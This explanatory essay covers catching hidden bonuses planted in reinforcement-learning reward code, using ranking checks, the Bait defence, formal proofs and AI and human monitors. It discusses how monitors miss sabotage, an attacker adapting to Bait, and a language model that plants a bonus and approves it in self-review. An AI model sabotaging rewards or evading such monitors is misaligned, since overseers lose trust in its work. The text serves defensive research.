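All three distances need a trusted reward to compare against. The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, described in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), needs only a person who can say which of two runs is better. If the reward's totals agree with the person on P pairs of runs and disagree on Q, with no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

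Suppose the tank's owner ranks a day at 60 °C above a day at 64 °C, and both above a day outside the band. The honest reward matches the owner's ranking on all three pairs and scores 1. With the bonus, it gets one pair wrong and scores 0.33. The large penalty no longer hides the fault, because the coefficient depends only on how the runs are ranked, not on the size of the gaps between them. But this works only if the owner includes a run at 64 °C. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ widely in behaviour, and found in their small test task that 12 well-chosen runs gave much the same coefficients as 1,200.

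In one study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose the better of two reward functions for an agent that must find food and water on a small grid. Participants who saw only the functions and a ranked set of example runs chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each function's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and 95% with a plot of the rankings added. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

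In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them could see the total reward for each example run, and six also saw the coefficient after every adjustment. Landers trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Nobody in either study was trying to hide anything, but the results suggest that people who can't predict behaviour from reward code do much better when they compare the reward totals with a ranking.

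### Submitting known bad behaviour

An owner may have to test a reward whose code they can't read, for example because it is in a vendor's compiled library. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Bait*. Some companies train language models for customers who keep the reward function on their own computers, and a customer could use a reward that teaches the model to be harmful. The company can't read the function, but it can choose which answers to submit to it.

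For each instruction, the model being trained normally writes 24 answers. Bait replaces six of them with openly harmful answers from another model. If the harmful answers receive at least as high an average reward as the rest, Bait treats the reward as harmful and reverses its sign for that group, so that training discourages the answers the original reward favored.

In the main experiment, a harmful reward raised the model's harmfulness score from 6.75 to 28.6 without Bait, but only to 6.8 with it. The model learned its legitimate task equally well with Bait. On two other tasks, the scores were 14.5 and 22.0 with Bait, compared with about 60 without it. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward had scored. The false alarm rate reached about 75% early in training, mostly because the model's own answers to the legitimate task were all earning zero and a tie counts as an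 alarm. These false alarms had little effect on training, since the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Bait added about 4% to computing time and 47% to memory use.

Huang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and gave low rewards to answers that looked like bait. Missed detections rose to about 30%, but the model did not become significantly more harmful, because the attacker kept mistaking the model's own harmful answers for bait and giving low rewards to the behaviour it was trying to reinforce.

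The idea should carry over to machines, although these experiments covered only language models. The tank's owner could keep a collection of wasteful runs, pair each with a sensible run, and check that the reward function always gives the sensible one a higher total. With b = 0.21, the day at 64 °C would earn more than the day at 60 °C, so the reward function would fail the check. The collection should include mildly wasteful runs as well as very wasteful ones, because a small bonus can outweigh only a little wasted energy.

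Choosing the bait is harder when the reward function is for a machine, though. Most people can recognise a harmful answer to a dangerous question, but 64 °C water is bad only because this owner wants to save energy. If the collection had no run with water that hot, the test would miss the bonus.

### Proving a property for every input

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every input, not only the 30,000 sampled, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. For the honest tank, the proof that extra energy never increases the reward is short, because the reward anywhere in the permitted band is minus the energy. No valid proof of this property exists for the sabotaged tank, however rare the condition that triggers the bonus.

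Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change that, since a language model can write the proof and the checker rejects it if it is wrong. The checker is a small, verified program, so it is almost impossible to slip an invalid proof past it. An owner could therefore accept a proof even from an author they don't trust, as long as the owner chose the property being proved.

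A 40-line reward function should be much easier to verify than an operating-system kernel, but deciding what to prove is difficult. For ordinary software, a common choice is to prove that the program cannot crash with a memory error, which every owner wants whatever the program is for. No comparable property separates good rewards from bad ones, and a proof about memory errors would miss the tank's bonus because the bonus never causes a crash.

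If the owner has written a complete specification, a proof can show that the code returns exactly the specified reward for every input. That would rule out a bonus anywhere in the function, but not one that another program adds afterwards. Without a complete specification, the owner has to supply individual properties, and a mistake in one of them is as damaging as it was in the property test. If "equal comfort" is defined as the same temperature, the checker will accept a proof that using more energy for equal comfort never raises the reward, and the sabotaged tank will still run at 64 °C.

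## The chance of being caught across several checks

None of these checks catches every hidden bonus, so a careful owner runs more than one. The chance of finding a bonus then depends on how many alarms people can investigate and whether the checks miss the same bonuses.

### Alarms and follow-up

Suppose 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Over 10,000 changes, it has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one and flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. Using odds is a faster way to get the same answer. The odds that a change is malicious are 1 to 9,999 before an alarm. An alarm multiplies them by 90 (0.9/0.01), to about 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

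*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers proposed 196,212 changes in 28 months. At that pace, 10,000 changes take about six weeks, so the monitor would raise three or four alarms per working day. An engineer who did nothing else could spend a little over two hours on each, roughly as long as the human auditors in Auditing Sabotage Bench had. If the engineer has time for only 20 of the 101 alarms and picks them at random, the chance of examining the malicious change falls from 90% to about 18%.

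Starting with the alarms marked as most serious may not help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that AI reviewers checking another model's work labelled 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false ones as major or critical.

Following up every alarm is more realistic for a reward file. If the file changes 50 times a year, even a false-alarm rate of 30% means only about 15 false alarms a year.

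Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of sabotage at the same false-alarm rate. One monitor might score 90% of malicious changes above every harmless one and score the other 10% no differently from harmless code. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches about 90% of the sabotage. Another might score every malicious change above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches nothing. An owner choosing a monitor should ask for its detection rate at a false-alarm rate the staff can handle.

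### Checks that miss the same faults

If two independent checks each catch 40% of hidden bonuses, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The pair catches only 40% if both checks catch the same bonuses, and 80% if they never catch the same one.

The owner also has to decide what counts as an alarm. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Following up whatever either one flags raises detection to 99%, with about 199 false alarms per 10,000 changes. Following up only what both flag lowers detection to 81%, but there is only about one false alarm per 10,000 changes, so nearly half the alarms are real. If the monitors tend to flag the same harmless oddities, requiring both to flag a change will produce more false alarms than this.

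Song's experiment measured the overlap in the errors that two language models caught. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model then caught 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 caught 64 (43%). Together they caught 85 (57%), compared with the 64% expected if their detections had been independent. GPT-5.4 caught 35 of the 56 errors that Opus had caught (63%) but only 29 of the 94 that Opus had missed, so its detection rate as a second check was 31%.

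The mixed pair caught more errors than two reviews by Opus, which caught only 64 between them, but it did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain over Opus may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer, rather than from using two different models. Song also could not check the Opus records against the model's raw output.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how much the bugs missed by models overlap with those missed by people. They collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was accepted, and the other half were found later. Claude Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Together, people and the model caught 82% of all the bugs, compared with the 86% expected if their misses had been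 independent. Their misses therefore overlapped modestly, and adding the model still helped a lot. However, the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, and a well-hidden bonus could be one of them.

Mixing models did not help in that study. Pooling three reviews by one OpenAI model raised detection from 57% to 61%, and pooling reviews by three different models gave 60%. In one case, every model tested approved a condition that did not do what the code comment and the description of the change said it was supposed to do. A saboteur's reassuring comment could mislead every AI reviewer in the same way, so at least one of them should review the code with the comments and description removed.

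Better models may also be more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam questions and older models, so the percentages don't transfer to code review, but the trend is a reason not to count three strong monitors as three independent checks.

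Human reviewers differ from one another much more than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for two people.

AI reviewers rarely raise some of the concerns that people do. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, looked at changes to the plain-language files that tell coding agents how to behave. As with reward weights, no test can establish whether a given rule in these files is right. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that people had raised. They rarely asked whether a rule was needed at all, and the same question exposes the tank's bonus. However, nobody substantively reviewed 72% of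 the changes.

### A model that reviews its own code

If the same language model writes the reward function and reviews it, the review is worth less than an independent check. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write corrections to software and then rate them. When the models rated the corrections in a new conversation, they separated working ones from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they did so in the same conversation, right after writing the corrections, the AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92, mostly because they rated broken code too highly. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect by itself. Starting a new conversation for each review therefore removes most of the problem and takes almost no extra effort.

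A model reviewing its own code can still catch some of its faults. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that reviewed their own provably vulnerable code flagged 70 of 89 cases. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that had translated programs from an old version of Python to the current one and sometimes changed what the programs did. When asked whether the behaviour was the same, the models caught about 68% of these changes overall, but individual models ranged from catching none of their own changes to catching all of them. Some models correctly explained how division differs between the two versions and then said that nothing had changed.

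All these faults were accidental. A model that had deliberately planted a bonus would have a reason to approve it in any conversation, so an owner worried about this shouldn't count self-review as a check.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model revise another's solutions to 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7's revisions raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed the tests from 72% to 90%, but GPT-5.5's revisions lowered the share for Claude's solutions from 91% to 83% because they broke more programs than they repaired. A reviewer of reward code should report problems and leave the editing to somebody else, because the reviewer's edits could introduce new faults.

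### Rare faults

In the code review experiments, every participant had a fault to find. An engineer who reviews real reward functions may never encounter a hidden bonus, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

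Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, studied the same question in computer security. Their participants, 30 students according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), looked for malicious emails without knowing how common they were. They were worse at detecting them when 1% of the emails were malicious than when 5% or 20% were. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) concludes that a filter that stops most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, and so more likely to succeed. Similarly, an AI reviewer that removes most faults from reward code could make the engineer who reads the code afterwards more likely to miss those that remain.

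Haste may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer. Code reviewers can usually do that, and reading a program is slower than glancing at a picture, so the fourfold increase in misses probably overstates the problem for code. Reviewers are still likely to miss a larger share of malicious changes when such changes are rare. An AI monitor that starts each review in a new conversation shouldn't have this problem, because it has no memory of earlier clean changes.

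*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including one in which two people searched together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In breast-cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image.

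Test cases also let the owner measure how good the review is. Suppose an owner slips 20 harmless-looking bonuses into the review queue over a year and removes each before any training. If reviewers catch 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error from about 48% to 85%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is based on the owner's own staff and code.

### Twice as many changes to review

A detection rate applies only to changes that somebody reviews. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, and each reviewer's load doubled.

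| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and approved the extra ones without comment. If a review with comments catches a hidden bonus 20% of the time and an approval without comment never does, the chance that a person catches it falls from about 8% to 4%, even though nobody has become worse at reviewing. Some reviewers read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the true figures could be higher.

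The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is decent evidence against a sudden wave of obviously broken code. We can infer little from it about hidden faults, since a reversal happens only after somebody has noticed a problem, traced it to a change and decided to undo that change instead of writing a correction. If every reward function in the company had contained a bonus like the tank's and nobody had noticed, the reversal rate would have been the same. He and colleagues also found no increase in bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after a change, but the tank's bonus would probably last for months. They warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

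Public projects seem to be moving the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. A developer who asks a model for a hidden bonus is the author of the sabotage and can't also be its reviewer.

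### Measures that change the odds

These figures support several rules that are easy to adopt. Reward changes should be submitted separately from other changes. In Yang, He and Zhou's sample, 69% of the changes to instruction files were bundled with other files, and in the bug benchmark AI reviewers did worse on large and mixed changes. Each reward change should also have its own proposal and a named reviewer who understands the plant. This keeps it out of the general queue, where a busy colleague might approve it without comment.

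That specialist, the AI reviewer and the property test can all use a specification that gives a reason for each reward term, but an error in it can then affect several checks at once. Suppose an ordinary review catches 20% of bonuses, an AI reviewer with the specification 80% and a property test 90%. If the checks were independent, only 1.6% of bonuses would escape all three (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1). If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong in a way that makes both the AI reviewer and the test miss the bonus, the share that escapes rises to about 9%, nearly six times as much. Having another engineer spend a few minutes checking the specification would then help more than adding a fourth monitor.

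The record of a change should show who proposed it, which model wrote it, what prompt that person used and who approved it. If the team fixes the versions of code it didn't write, such as the simulator and the training library, somebody has to approve each update. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives similar general advice. Its Secure Software Development Framework recommends that software producers protect code from tampering, review it, and keep records of where its components came from. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes an option to require two people to approve changes to chosen parts of a system.

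### Deterrence

A check can prevent sabotage that it would probably have missed. Suppose an employee gains G if a bonus survives and loses L if somebody discovers it, and the chance of discovery is p. The attempt has a negative expected value when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × G, which means

p > G / (G + L)

If losing a job and a reputation would be a loss 24 times as large as the gain from hiding the bonus, a 4% chance of being caught is enough to cancel the expected gain. Even ordinary code review might catch it that often.

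The argument depends on discovery leading to punishment. An engineer whose hidden bonus looks like a typing error may only have to apologize. If only one discovery in ten leads to a penalty, the required chance of discovery rises from 4% to about 29%. Keeping a record of each engineer's corrections also helps here, because repeated errors are harder to excuse.

An outsider with a false name has little to lose, so L is close to zero and the required chance of discovery is close to 100%. The person behind Jia Tan lost two years of work when the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered, so making trust slow to earn gives an attacker something to lose. A language model has no salary or reputation. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that deters the model only if it expects this to happen and has aims that would be frustrated as a result. The model can also try again with almost no effort. If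 the checks catch 80% of malicious bonuses and a model plants ten, the chance that they miss at least one is 89%.

The same ten attempts are almost certain to produce at least one discovery, though. An owner who treats it as an isolated bug will fix that one and leave any undetected bonuses in place. If there is a record of which account or model wrote each reward change, the owner can instead pull every change from the same source and retest them all.
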